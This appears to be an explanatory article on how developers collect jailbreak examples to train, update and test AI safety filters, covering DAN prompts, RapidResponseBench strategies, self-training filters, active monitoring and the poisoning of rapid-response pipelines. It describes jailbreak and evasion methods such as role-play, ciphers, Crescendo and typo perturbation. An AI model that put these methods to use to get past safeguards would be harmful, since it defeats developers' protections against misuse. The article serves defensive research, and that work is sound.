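# Access to adversarial attack examples for training and filtering AI models

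## What attack examples are and how developers use them

An attack example is a prompt or conversation that got past an AI model's safeguards, or that someone wrote to try to get past them. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which produce text and increasingly carry out tasks in response to written instructions. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers, and add filters to catch what the training misses. Users have looked for ways past both since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers collect the prompts that work to find the gaps in these safeguards.

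A harmless case has the same structure as a dangerous one. Suppose a bookshop instructs its chat assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The customer then asks for a ten-question school quiz on the last chapter, with an answer key for the teacher. The assistant writes the quiz, and the answer key names the gardener as the murderer. The quiz request is the attack example, because it seeks the same secret as the first question in different wording.

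A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its developer wanted it to refuse. The quiz trick is a narrow jailbreak because it gets at the endings of novels and little else. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal only if the same added text draws out forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. Many jailbreaks could fall between these two in scope. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on an industry proposal to grade jailbreaks by scope, among other things.

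The best-known early universal jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" or DAN prompts, which told ChatGPT to play a character who had no rules to follow. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the first of them to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted these jailbreaks posted only one. Even so, the jailbreaks often worked. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, gave usable answers to about 5% of plain questions about illegal activity. With a jailbreak prompt attached, it answered 52% on average, and 100% with the most effective prompt.

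Those last two percentages are attack success rates, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden result. The rate depends on what counts as success. Shen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the response answered the question, so a general account of what a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) is, with no steps for building one, counted as a failure. Many studies now use a second AI model as a judge, which compares the response with the attacker's goal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, describes this procedure formally. Success rates from separate studies are hard to compare because studies use different judges and allow the attacker different numbers of tries.

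Prompt injection is a related attack in which the victim is the model's user. A third party hides an instruction in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's interests. For example, an assistant that summarises a person's mail might read a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Some writers also use the term for instructions that users type themselves. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately.

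### Training, filtering and testing

The most direct way to use an attack example is to train the model on it, which is called adversarial training. The developer pairs the prompt with the response the model should have given, usually a refusal, and adjusts the model until it is likely to give that response. The training data must also include ordinary requests, because a model trained only on refusals will start refusing harmless requests.

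Developers can use the same example to train a classifier, also called a filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that watch an interaction and block the main model from responding when a request or an output looks harmful. To build one, a developer collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless and trains the smaller model to tell them apart. An attack example adds a harmful case that the current classifier misses.

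A false positive occurs when a classifier blocks a harmless request. Developers accept some false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold still obtains only something harmless. As a result of this safety margin, users have some reasonable questions refused. More examples of real attacks could in principle let a developer narrow the margin, but this isn't guaranteed.

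Developers also use attack examples as tests, running a list of them against the model or the classifier and counting how many succeed. The list has to be separate from the training data, or the score measures memorisation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with harmless questions in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. When they compared defences on a standard set of these questions, one method scored best, but its training data had included that set, so they disregarded the comparison.

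A fixed list also cannot simulate an attacker who studies the defence and adapts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's models, cites findings that such adaptive attacks get past most existing defences. A list of single prompts also misses attacks that unfold over a conversation. In *Explained*, Kumari describes one that Microsoft identified, called Crescendo. The attacker starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden subject, often in fewer than ten exchanges. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic raised the same objection to single-prompt tests in November 2026.

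Some testers measure the cost of jailbreaking a model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test that measured, under identical conditions, how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

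### What adversarial training guarantees

The mathematics of adversarial training comes from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a program mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a developer should first state exactly which attacks a model must withstand and then train for that. With A for the set of attacks, and in notation that suits language models, their objective is

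$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a(x), y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D is the distribution of requests, x is one request from it, and y is the response the developer wants. The attack a turns x into a reworded request, a(x). The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The goal is to choose the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible when the attacker picks, for each request, the attack in A that makes the loss largest. Training alternates between searching for the attack that does the most damage to the current model and adjusting the model to withstand it.

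Suppose training succeeds and brings the whole expression down to some small value ε. No single attack can do more damage than the worst one, so for every attack a in A

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, a(x), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'\in A} L(\theta, a'(x), y)\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

This guarantee is strong because it holds for every attack in A, including those nobody has tried yet. But the expression doesn't include the loss on an attack b outside A, so two models can reach the same ε even if one always refuses b and the other always complies. A model may well resist b because it has learned something general, but the training objective gives no reason to count on that.

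For images, A can be defined as all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount, and a computer can search that set thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around sample images and kept finding attacks of about the same strength, which is decent evidence, though not proof, that they had not missed a much stronger one. Nobody has a comparable definition for language. A question can be disguised as a quiz, a translation or a ten-step conversation, and there is no agreed way to measure how far each of these is from the original question. In practice, A includes only the attacks the developer has examples of and those its tools can generate, which is why access to examples matters.

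Hu and colleagues measured how poorly a defence can protect against attacks outside its training set. They tested several defences for Llama3-8B, a small open model, on 100 harmful requests. One defence trained the model partly on attacks from GCG, an automated search that adds an odd-looking string of characters to a request. This training cut GCG's success rate from 39% of the requests to 4%. The training did not include prompts made by "inpainting", in which a separate AI model starts from a harmful answer and fills in a natural-sounding prompt that would lead to it. Those prompts succeeded 77% of the time.

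They attribute the problem partly to D as well as A. Developers cannot average over all possible requests, so they average over a finite list, which may not include requests in the past tense or in another language. Their remedy was to add inpainting prompts to the training data, which reduced inpainting's success rate to 32%. This solves less of the problem than it appears to, because the model had now trained on the kind of attack that had done the most damage in the test.

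In these experiments, both the number and the quality of the examples mattered a lot. Inpainting attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the training data had one inpainting prompt per harmful request, and 22% of the time when it had sixteen. Training on sixteen prompts that had failed to draw the harmful answer even from an undefended model gave less protection than training on one prompt that had worked. All of the adversarial training also increased needless refusals. In a test of such refusals, the original model complied with 66% of the requests, and the adversarially trained versions complied with about 46%.

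Other researchers simulate jailbreaks without prompts by altering the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods of this kind have the same weakness in another form, because they keep inducing one kind of misbehaviour, often plain compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also produce role-play, computer code and answers in other languages. The paper proposes training against many different alterations at once.

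Something similar had happened to the DAN prompts in real use. The main families of jailbreak prompts succeeded 10% of the time on average against the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, down from 69% against the March version. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. The new version refused even to add one and one when the request was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt, which suggests that the safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the request. Adding random typos to 10% of the words then raised the success rate of the most effective remaining prompt from 48% to 86%. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current filters work, but they show that a defence can fit known examples closely and still miss slight variations of them.

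### Where examples come from

User traffic is the most obvious source of attack examples. A developer that runs its model as an online service can search users' conversations for real attacks, though it finds them only after someone has used them. Learning from traffic is also risky because attackers can deliberately send misleading data. NIST (2025) describes how senders of malicious email flooded Gmail with millions of messages to try to corrupt its spam filter, which Google kept updating from newly received mail.

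Attacks also appear in public forums, but sometimes only after a delay. Shen and colleagues tracked one family of jailbreaks that started on Discord, a platform of invitation-only chat groups, and took 142 days to reach Reddit. Members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

Outside researchers report attacks they find, sometimes for a reward, but they don't always get a reply. Shen and colleagues notified five organisations, including OpenAI, and one had replied by the time they submitted their paper. Developers also ask people to attack their models, which is called red teaming. These people may be employees, contractors, volunteers in a competition or government specialists. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS.

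AI models can also write attacks in any quantity and at little cost, but it is not yet known how closely these synthetic attacks resemble the ones people will try.

The remaining source of attack examples is other companies, whose examples are useful because jailbreaks often carry over between models. Most of the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection were written for ChatGPT, but the best of them succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that an attacker can exploit this by perfecting a universal attack on an open model and then using the same text on a larger proprietary one.

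### Degrees of disclosure

Whoever finds a jailbreak decides who else will see it, and the choices run from complete secrecy to complete openness:

- The finder withholds the example, or shares it only within a closed group, as the Discord users did.
- The finder gives it to one developer under a confidentiality agreement. That developer can repair its own model, while others with the same weakness may never hear of it.
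- The finder reports it privately to those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.
- The finder makes it public at once, for every developer and every attacker.

A developer may also receive a report of an attack without the example itself. When a jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of the flaw.

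How much access to real attack examples matters depends on two things that developers cannot determine from the training objective. The first is whether a defence built from written rules or synthetic attacks works against real attackers. The second is how much harm occurs, and how many harmless requests are blocked, if developers wait for real attacks to appear.

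## Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one observed example

A developer that cannot foresee every attack can still try to respond quickly to the ones that occur. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter that has learned from just one successful jailbreak can block the whole family of similar ones. They started from the poor record of fixed defences, some of which outsiders had broken within hours of release.

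Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had already suggested part of the idea in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which Greenblatt (2024) first posted in January 2024. It proposed an automated system that would read jailbreak forums, test the latest prompts and generate training data for a filter. In a November 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues built and measured a method of this kind and named it. The method's premise still holds for newer filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a much more robust system than its predecessor, but concedes that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually develop new attacks.

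### The benchmark

Peng and colleagues built a test called RapidResponseBench from six jailbreak strategies that other researchers had published. Each strategy has an original form and an altered one.

| Strategy | Original form | Altered form |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second AI model rewrites a request until the target answers it | The same, with some words translated, misspelled or scrambled |
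| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a routine task, such as completing a table or a program | The task is to complete a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks the model to attach warnings to harmful answers instead of refusing | The prompt adds a second instruction that competes with the model's safety training |
| Many-shot | The prompt opens with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies | The prompt has more of these exchanges |
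| Crescendo | The conversation moves gradually towards the forbidden subject | The user also writes in code |
| Cipher | The user writes the request in code | The user chooses a different code |

The researchers train the defence only on original forms. They then test it on new prompts in the original form and on prompts in the altered form, which simulate an attacker who notices a repair and adjusts. Training and the two tests each use a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

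They attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They protected each model with Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta that checks a prompt before the model answers it. To measure false positives, they used WildChat, a public collection of messages people had sent to ChatGPT, excluding the inappropriate ones.

### From one example to a thousand

One prompt is too little to train a filter on, so the method first generates more like it, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. They give a language model the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarises the strategy behind the jailbreak, then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to the new request.

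In the bookshop example from the previous section, the observed jailbreak is the school quiz whose answer key names the murderer. The language model might summarise it as "ask for a teaching exercise whose answers contain the secret". It could then write one prompt asking for a quiz whose answer key gives away the staff discount code, and another asking for a quiz that reveals a customer's order. All these prompts use the same trick to extract different secrets, so a filter trained on them is more likely to learn the trick.

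The researchers generated about 1,000 imitations per strategy, which gave them roughly 6,000 harmful prompts for each of the two open models and 5,000 for GPT-4o, because the many-shot attack had never worked on it. They added an equal number of harmless WildChat messages, trained the filter on one pass through the mixture, and set its threshold so that the system refused as many harmless prompts as before.

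Some of the imitations were poor. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but became a question about how to build a neighbourhood emergency alarm from household items. The training sets contained close to 1,000 imitations per strategy, so the researchers can't have discarded many, and they probably trained on harmless prompts like this one with the label "harmful".

Even so, the imitations made a large difference. When the filter was trained on only the one observed example of each strategy, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over original and altered forms. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers had repeated the single example in the first case until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from the variety of the prompts rather than their number. The quality of the model that wrote the imitations mattered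 less. Moving from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced successful attacks by about 40%, and not every increase in size helped.

In the training objective from the previous section, proliferation expands the set A with variants of attacks that attackers have already found. It has no obvious way to add a strategy that nobody has observed.

### Five defences compared

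Peng and colleagues gave the same examples and imitations to five defences:

- **Regex.** A language model writes regular expressions, which are search patterns for particular arrangements of characters. The system blocks any prompt that matches one.
- **Guard fine-tuning.** The developer trains the filter itself on the examples, as described above.
- **Embedding.** A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model learns to separate harmful lists from harmless ones.
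- **Guard few-shot.** The filter's training stays as it was, but with each new prompt it also receives the five known attacks that resemble it most.
- **Defense prompt.** A language model writes a short reminder of the model's principles, which the system attaches to the user's message.

Fine-tuning did best. After one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original forms and by 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged over the three models. Regular expressions also did well on the original forms, with a reduction of more than 93%, but they and the embedding method lost much more of their effect on the altered forms. The reminder sometimes worked better on altered attacks than on the originals.

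The paper doesn't isolate the cause of the gap between fine-tuning and regular expressions. One plausible explanation is that regular expressions depend on the characters in a prompt, which an attacker can change by misspelling a word or switching to another code. The fine-tuned filter is a language model that already represents some of the meaning of a text, so training can attach the label "harmful" to features that remain when the spelling changes. The experiments on proliferation fit this explanation. The full set of imitations reduced successful attacks roughly ninefold for fine-tuning but only halved them for regular expressions, as one would expect if each new pattern covers little beyond the prompts it was written for.

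Suppose, for illustration, that attackers make 10,000 attempts and that 30% of them, or 3,000, succeed before the repair. The repair's 240-fold reduction leaves about 12 successes if attackers keep using the original form, but the reduction is only 15-fold if they switch to the altered form, which leaves 200. Attackers have good reason to switch once the original form stops working, so 200 is the more realistic figure.

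The larger factor is also imprecise. The test on original forms used 100 requests, six strategies and three models, which makes about 1,800 attempts if each request was tried once with each strategy on each model. At the same assumed starting rate, 540 attempts would succeed before the repair and two or three after it. Two more successes after the repair would have cut the factor almost in half.

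All five defences refused more harmless messages than the original system, and fine-tuning raised refusals the least. That comparison is biased towards fine-tuning, because the filter was trained on WildChat messages as examples of harmless text and then tested on other WildChat messages. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. The test also can't show whether the filter had learned to block disguised messages even when they were harmless. Few people send ChatGPT harmless questions in Morse code, so a filter that blocked all Morse code would refuse very few harmless WildChat messages.

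### Whether the first example arrives in time

The benchmark starts with a successful jailbreak that the developer already knows about, but in practice someone has to recognise it first. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can't check answers thoroughly while sending them, but can detect the harmful ones afterwards. In their experiments, they used another language model to judge which attacks had succeeded. If such a judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the developer won't train on the attacks that produce it. The test results wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they depend on the same judge.

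Clear jailbreaks are easier to collect than borderline ones. *PatchBench* (2026), a collection of verified failures for testing repairs made inside a model, accepts a jailbreak only if the model gave practical help with a clearly harmful request, and excludes vague or suggestive answers. This makes sense for a benchmark, because it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked when the answer is borderline. But a live service also has to deal with borderline answers, and a repair process that trains only on clear failures could miss attacks that extract harmful help in small pieces.

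Peng and colleagues write that rapid response also requires developers to find new jailbreaks before malicious users can exploit them. They suggest rewarding outside researchers and monitoring traffic, which would help most if the majority of people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm and use strategies similar to those of malicious users. Their experiments don't test this assumption. Jailbreaks can also stay within private groups for months, like the Discord family that Shen and colleagues followed.

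### Attackers who choose their own variants

Peng and colleagues chose the altered forms themselves, without adjusting them to the repaired filter. The benchmark's results, like those from any fixed list of attacks, therefore probably overstate how well the repair would hold against attackers who adapt. They also warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks that exploit its weaknesses.

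The six altered forms also stay close to their originals. None of the tests trained a filter on five strategies and then attacked it with the sixth, which would have shown whether learning carries over from one family to another. Other work suggests that this depends heavily on the families. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on different combinations of attacks and tested it on unfamiliar ones. Training on ReNeLLM together with CodeAttack, which hides requests in computer code, protected well against unfamiliar attacks. PAIR together with FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text, helped less. The paper suggests that similarities in the prompts' underlying meaning may explain the difference, but it doesn't establish this. If this is right, the value of an observed jailbreak depends on which jailbreak it is, and a developer that waits for examples can't choose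 which ones it gets.

The best argument for updating filters is that they do badly without updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard that blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts. The share fell to 50%, 20% and 12% with three disguises absent from its training. A 15-fold reduction on altered attacks would be a large improvement, even if a determined attacker could undo much of it.

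### Later use of the method

In May 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response among the safeguards in its ASL-3 deployment standard, a stricter set of protections aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would need to improve its defences quickly. It also had to repair a filter under pressure after the report on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is covered in a separate section below.

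The most detailed account of the idea in commercial use comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a small filter to banks and other customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates this filter. Staff confirm a new attack technique and collect at least 30 examples of it. A language model then derives rewriting rules from the examples and applies those rules to ordinary harmful and harmless requests, producing about 4,000 training samples per update.

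Two features of this system address weaknesses in the original method. A second program checks every sample and sends back those with the wrong label, which should catch imitations like the request for a neighbourhood alarm. Half of the samples are harmless, and for a new jailbreak technique they are disguised the same way as the harmful ones. The filter can learn from a harmless question in classical Chinese, for instance, that classical Chinese is not dangerous in itself. The safeguard on GPT-3.5 that refused to add one and one inside an old jailbreak prompt seems to have lacked such training.

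Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own figures, and two months is a short trial. The system also starts from at least 30 examples, which suggests that one is too few for regular use, at least when the system has to derive general rules from them.

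No published study among these repeats the one-example experiment on a current model. The closest, *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), is a rerun with newer components, but it started from 300 examples of each strategy rather than one. They updated Llama Guard 4 on three of the six strategies, using Google's Gemini models to write the imitations. The updated filter wrongly blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of harmless messages in four collections, so false positives seem to remain modest with the newer components.

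Huang and colleagues ran the method mainly to show how it can fail. By tampering with 1% of the training data, they could make the updated filter block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless question, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. Redwood Research had warned of such tampering in its 2024 proposal, and the risk is serious for any developer that trains automatically on prompts from strangers. A screening model that checked incoming examples missed about 10% of the corrupted ones. In a separate test, using a model hardened against manipulation to write the imitations removed the effect completely. Huang and colleagues expect more persistent attackers to defeat this protection too.

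They conclude that a rapid-response system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to tampering. Their experiments support a weaker claim, since the hardened model blocked the attack in the one setting where they tried it. But human review of the incoming examples, the most obvious additional safeguard, would take up some of the time that automation saves.

### Whether one success is already too many

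Updating a filter can't undo an answer that a user has already received. The developer can accept a few successful attacks and then repair the filter if the answers are insults or spam emails, but the 200 successes in the earlier example would be intolerable if the answers could help someone kill thousands of people. At that example's success rate of 2%, an attacker who could keep trying, with each attempt independent of the last, would have an even chance of at least one success after 35 attempts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can directly cause substantial harm.

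The counterargument is that one answer is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research assumes that a small group of non-experts would need hundreds or even thousands of answers to build a biological weapon, because the model would be acting as an adviser over a long project. This gives the developer many chances to notice. If monitoring catches each dangerous query with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of catching a user within n queries is

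$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is only 5% and n is 100, P is 99.4%. The developer would then ban the user and inform the police, and identity checks would make it hard for the user to return under another name.

The figure depends heavily on both of its inputs. Redwood Research acknowledges in a footnote that 1 to 30 queries might be dangerous if the model occasionally gives exceptionally good answers, though it considers this unlikely. With ten queries, the chance of catching the user falls to 40%. If 200 people each made 100 queries, about one would be expected to escape detection, so the proposal includes shutting down or tightening the service if several serious investigations are open at once.

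The formula's weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may well get past it a hundred times in a row, in which case the formula no longer applies. A quick update is most useful in this case, because it limits how long any one jailbreak works and forces the attacker to look for another.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this into a model of risk. Their imaginary developer adds newly discovered jailbreaks to the training data and updates its models every 24 hours. Let r be the number of harmful requests that an attacker needs answered, Q the number that an unprotected model would answer per day, and E(r) the extra time that it takes to get past the safeguards. Then

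$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}\big(r/Q\big)$$

p_pre is the chance that an attempt to cause large-scale harm succeeds after a given time with an unprotected model, and p_post is the same chance with safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 300 answers and can get ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If frequent updates add 60 days of searching for new jailbreaks, the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

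Clymer and colleagues also simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level. They therefore consider one month enough time for a developer to respond by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

This result depends on how the researchers define an attempt. In their model, nobody can cause large-scale harm without spending at least two weeks on it. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and write that the argument is hard to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. They think the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards fast enough to stop harms that develop within days.

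The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many answers a person needs to build a weapon or commit a crime, and over what period. Redwood Research estimates that cybercrime would take many more queries than a biological attack, perhaps over 100,000 before the damage reached $100 million, because the main danger is that AI makes ordinary hacking cheaper. On that estimate, a filter that improves within a day of each new jailbreak could prevent most of the harm. The case for such a filter is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody has established how many answers an attack requires and a mistaken estimate could lead to many deaths. Developers can depend less on the estimate by adding other barriers. Anthropic, for example, combines its filters with access controls, safety training and later review of conversations. Of these measures, only the safety training applies to a model that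 people can download and run themselves, since they can leave out the filter.

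## Keeping a filter current from user traffic

Peng and colleagues started from a jailbreak that somebody had already spotted. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer with an online service could instead keep a filter up to date by retraining it weekly on recent traffic, without paying people to label the messages.

### Ten months of reconstructed traffic

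Privacy rules prevented Piet and colleagues from using a company's real traffic, so they assembled a substitute covering February to December 2023. It contains 19,650 harmless messages and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The harmless messages come from WildChat, the collection that Peng and colleagues also used, and carry their real dates. To find any jailbreaks hidden among them, Piet's team had a model answer every message, and a moderation program flagged 1,200 of the answers as toxic. The team then read the messages that had produced those answers and found 54 jailbreaks.

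Few of the other jailbreaks came from logged conversations. About 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 jailbreaks and a record of their votes over time from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. They weighted half of the draws towards jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would probably find first, and half towards those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might follow. They then inserted a different harmful request into each one.

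The remaining 900 or so came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, which needed a lot of cleaning. Only about a third of the 2,674 distinct prompts it listed as jailbreaks were jailbreaks that could be combined with any harmful request. Many of the rest were long role-play stories written to obtain one kind of explicit text. A developer that gathers examples from forums would probably have to do similar sorting.

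This reconstruction makes the filter's task easier than it would be in a live service. The 3,000 prompts are drawn from 76 jailbreaks, so each jailbreak appears about 40 times on average, and the filter often sees text it has already trained on with a new request inserted. The simulation also introduces each jailbreak on the day its popularity peaks, which leaves out the period when only a few people know about it and a developer would most like to catch it.

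### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model as the filter, using one month of human-labeled messages. The filter reads only the user's prompt, so it can block an attack before the main model answers. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The researchers then tried self-training. Each week, the current filter labeled all the new messages as harmful or harmless. The researchers added those messages to the training data as if the labels were correct, and trained a new filter on everything collected so far.

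A filter can improve by training on its own labels. In the bookshop example, suppose the filter already recognises the school quiz whose answer key names the murderer. Customers then start asking for a crossword with the same secret in its solutions. The crossword is similar enough to the quiz for the filter to label it harmful, and after retraining on that label the filter is better at recognising crosswords. It may then recognise a word search that it would have missed a week earlier. This works as long as each new trick resembles the ones before it.

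| Filter | Jailbreaks missed at a 1% false positive rate | Jailbreaks missed at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training did as well as paying people to label every message. The researchers compared the filters at equal false positive rates, so the benefit consists entirely of fewer missed attacks. At the 1% rate, this benefit is smaller than the margin of error they report for the unchanged filter (two percentage points), so the result at 0.1% is more convincing.

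The lower rate is also more useful because jailbreaks are rare. The 54 hidden jailbreaks made up about 0.3% of the WildChat messages. At the same share, a million messages to a live service would include about 2,700 jailbreaks. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would block about 10,000 of the harmless messages, while one with a 0.1% rate would block about 1,000.

Self-training was less reliable when the researchers tried to save money on it. With only one week of human labels, the weekly retrained filter missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at the 1% rate, slightly more than a filter that was never retrained, although retraining still helped at a stricter setting. Retraining on only the half of the messages that the filter was least sure about raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. In a cheaper design that trained only the filter's last layer, self-training raised the miss rate from 3.6% to 4.4%,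 while human labels lowered it to 0.1%.

These failures have a plausible common cause. When the filter mislabels a jailbreak as harmless, it trains on that jailbreak as an example of harmless text, which makes the same mistake more likely the following week. Human labels break this cycle. A developer that can't afford to have people label everything could still have them check a sample each week, which would at least show whether the filter's labels had begun to go wrong.

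Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the filter or don't design prompts to avoid it, and they leave out attacks spread over several messages. They found that jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023, but they may change faster once attackers adapt to the filter.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

To find jailbreaks unlike any in the training data, the researchers built a second system, active monitoring, which ignores the style of a prompt and tests what it can do. It works in three steps:

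1. A moderation program checks the main model's answers and keeps only the conversations with a harmful one.
2. A language model separates the disguise in the user's prompt from the harmful request inside it. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same disguise, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

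In the bookshop example, the system would take the quiz prompt, replace the murderer's name with the staff discount code, a customer's address and other secrets in turn, and count how many the prompt extracted. Peng and colleagues used a similar substitution to generate variants of a known jailbreak, but this system uses it to recognise an unknown one.

The monitoring system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It did worse than the weekly filter overall but much better on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested both on prompts from two automated methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which adds odd-looking strings of characters. Among the prompts that had produced a harmful answer, the monitoring system caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, compared with 14% and 10% for the weekly filter.

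Monitoring also caught about 43% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset that the weekly filter had missed. Since the filter missed so few, adding the monitor's findings raised the detection rate only from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The monitor is therefore most useful as a safeguard against a sudden change in attacks.

The monitor misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, because its third step excludes them by design. GCG's nonsense strings also sometimes confused the model that separates disguise from request. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million messages. The researchers therefore suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts rather than to retrain the filter automatically.

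### The theory of learning from past attacks

Security specialists debated whether to prepare for attacks or react to them long before language models existed, and many considered reacting a mistake. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that, under certain conditions, a defender who learns from past attacks does almost as well as one who chose the best fixed defence in advance.

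They describe security as a repeated game. A system has a set E of weak points, and an attack a uses one or more of them. The defender has a budget B and spends an amount d(e) on each weak point e. Some weak points are harder to defend than others, which the number w(e) expresses. An attack then costs the attacker

$$\text{cost}(a,d)=\sum_{e\in a}\frac{d(e)}{w(e)}$$

In each round, the defender divides the budget, and then the attacker, who can see the division, chooses an attack. The attacker pays the cost and collects a reward, and the defender learns which weak points the attack used. Defence in this model makes attacks expensive but never stops them completely. The hope is that attackers will eventually find something more worthwhile to do.

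The learning defender starts with no knowledge of the weak points. If n(e) is the number of attacks so far that have used e, the share of the budget for e in the next round is

$$\frac{d(e)}{B}=\frac{\beta^{-n(e)/w(e)}}{\sum_{e'}\beta^{-n(e')/w(e')}}$$

The sum runs over the weak points attackers have already used. The number β lies between 0 and 1, and the smaller it is, the more of the budget the defender moves after each attack.

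Suppose a filter has two weak points, role-play and secret codes, which are equally hard to defend. The developer has one unit of effort to divide between them. Because β is ½, each attack doubles the weight of the weak point it used. Each attack is worth 1 to the attacker.

| Round | Effort on role-play | Effort on codes | Attack | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Role-play | 0 |
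| 2 | 1 | 0 | Codes | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Role-play | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Role-play | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Role-play | 0.80 |

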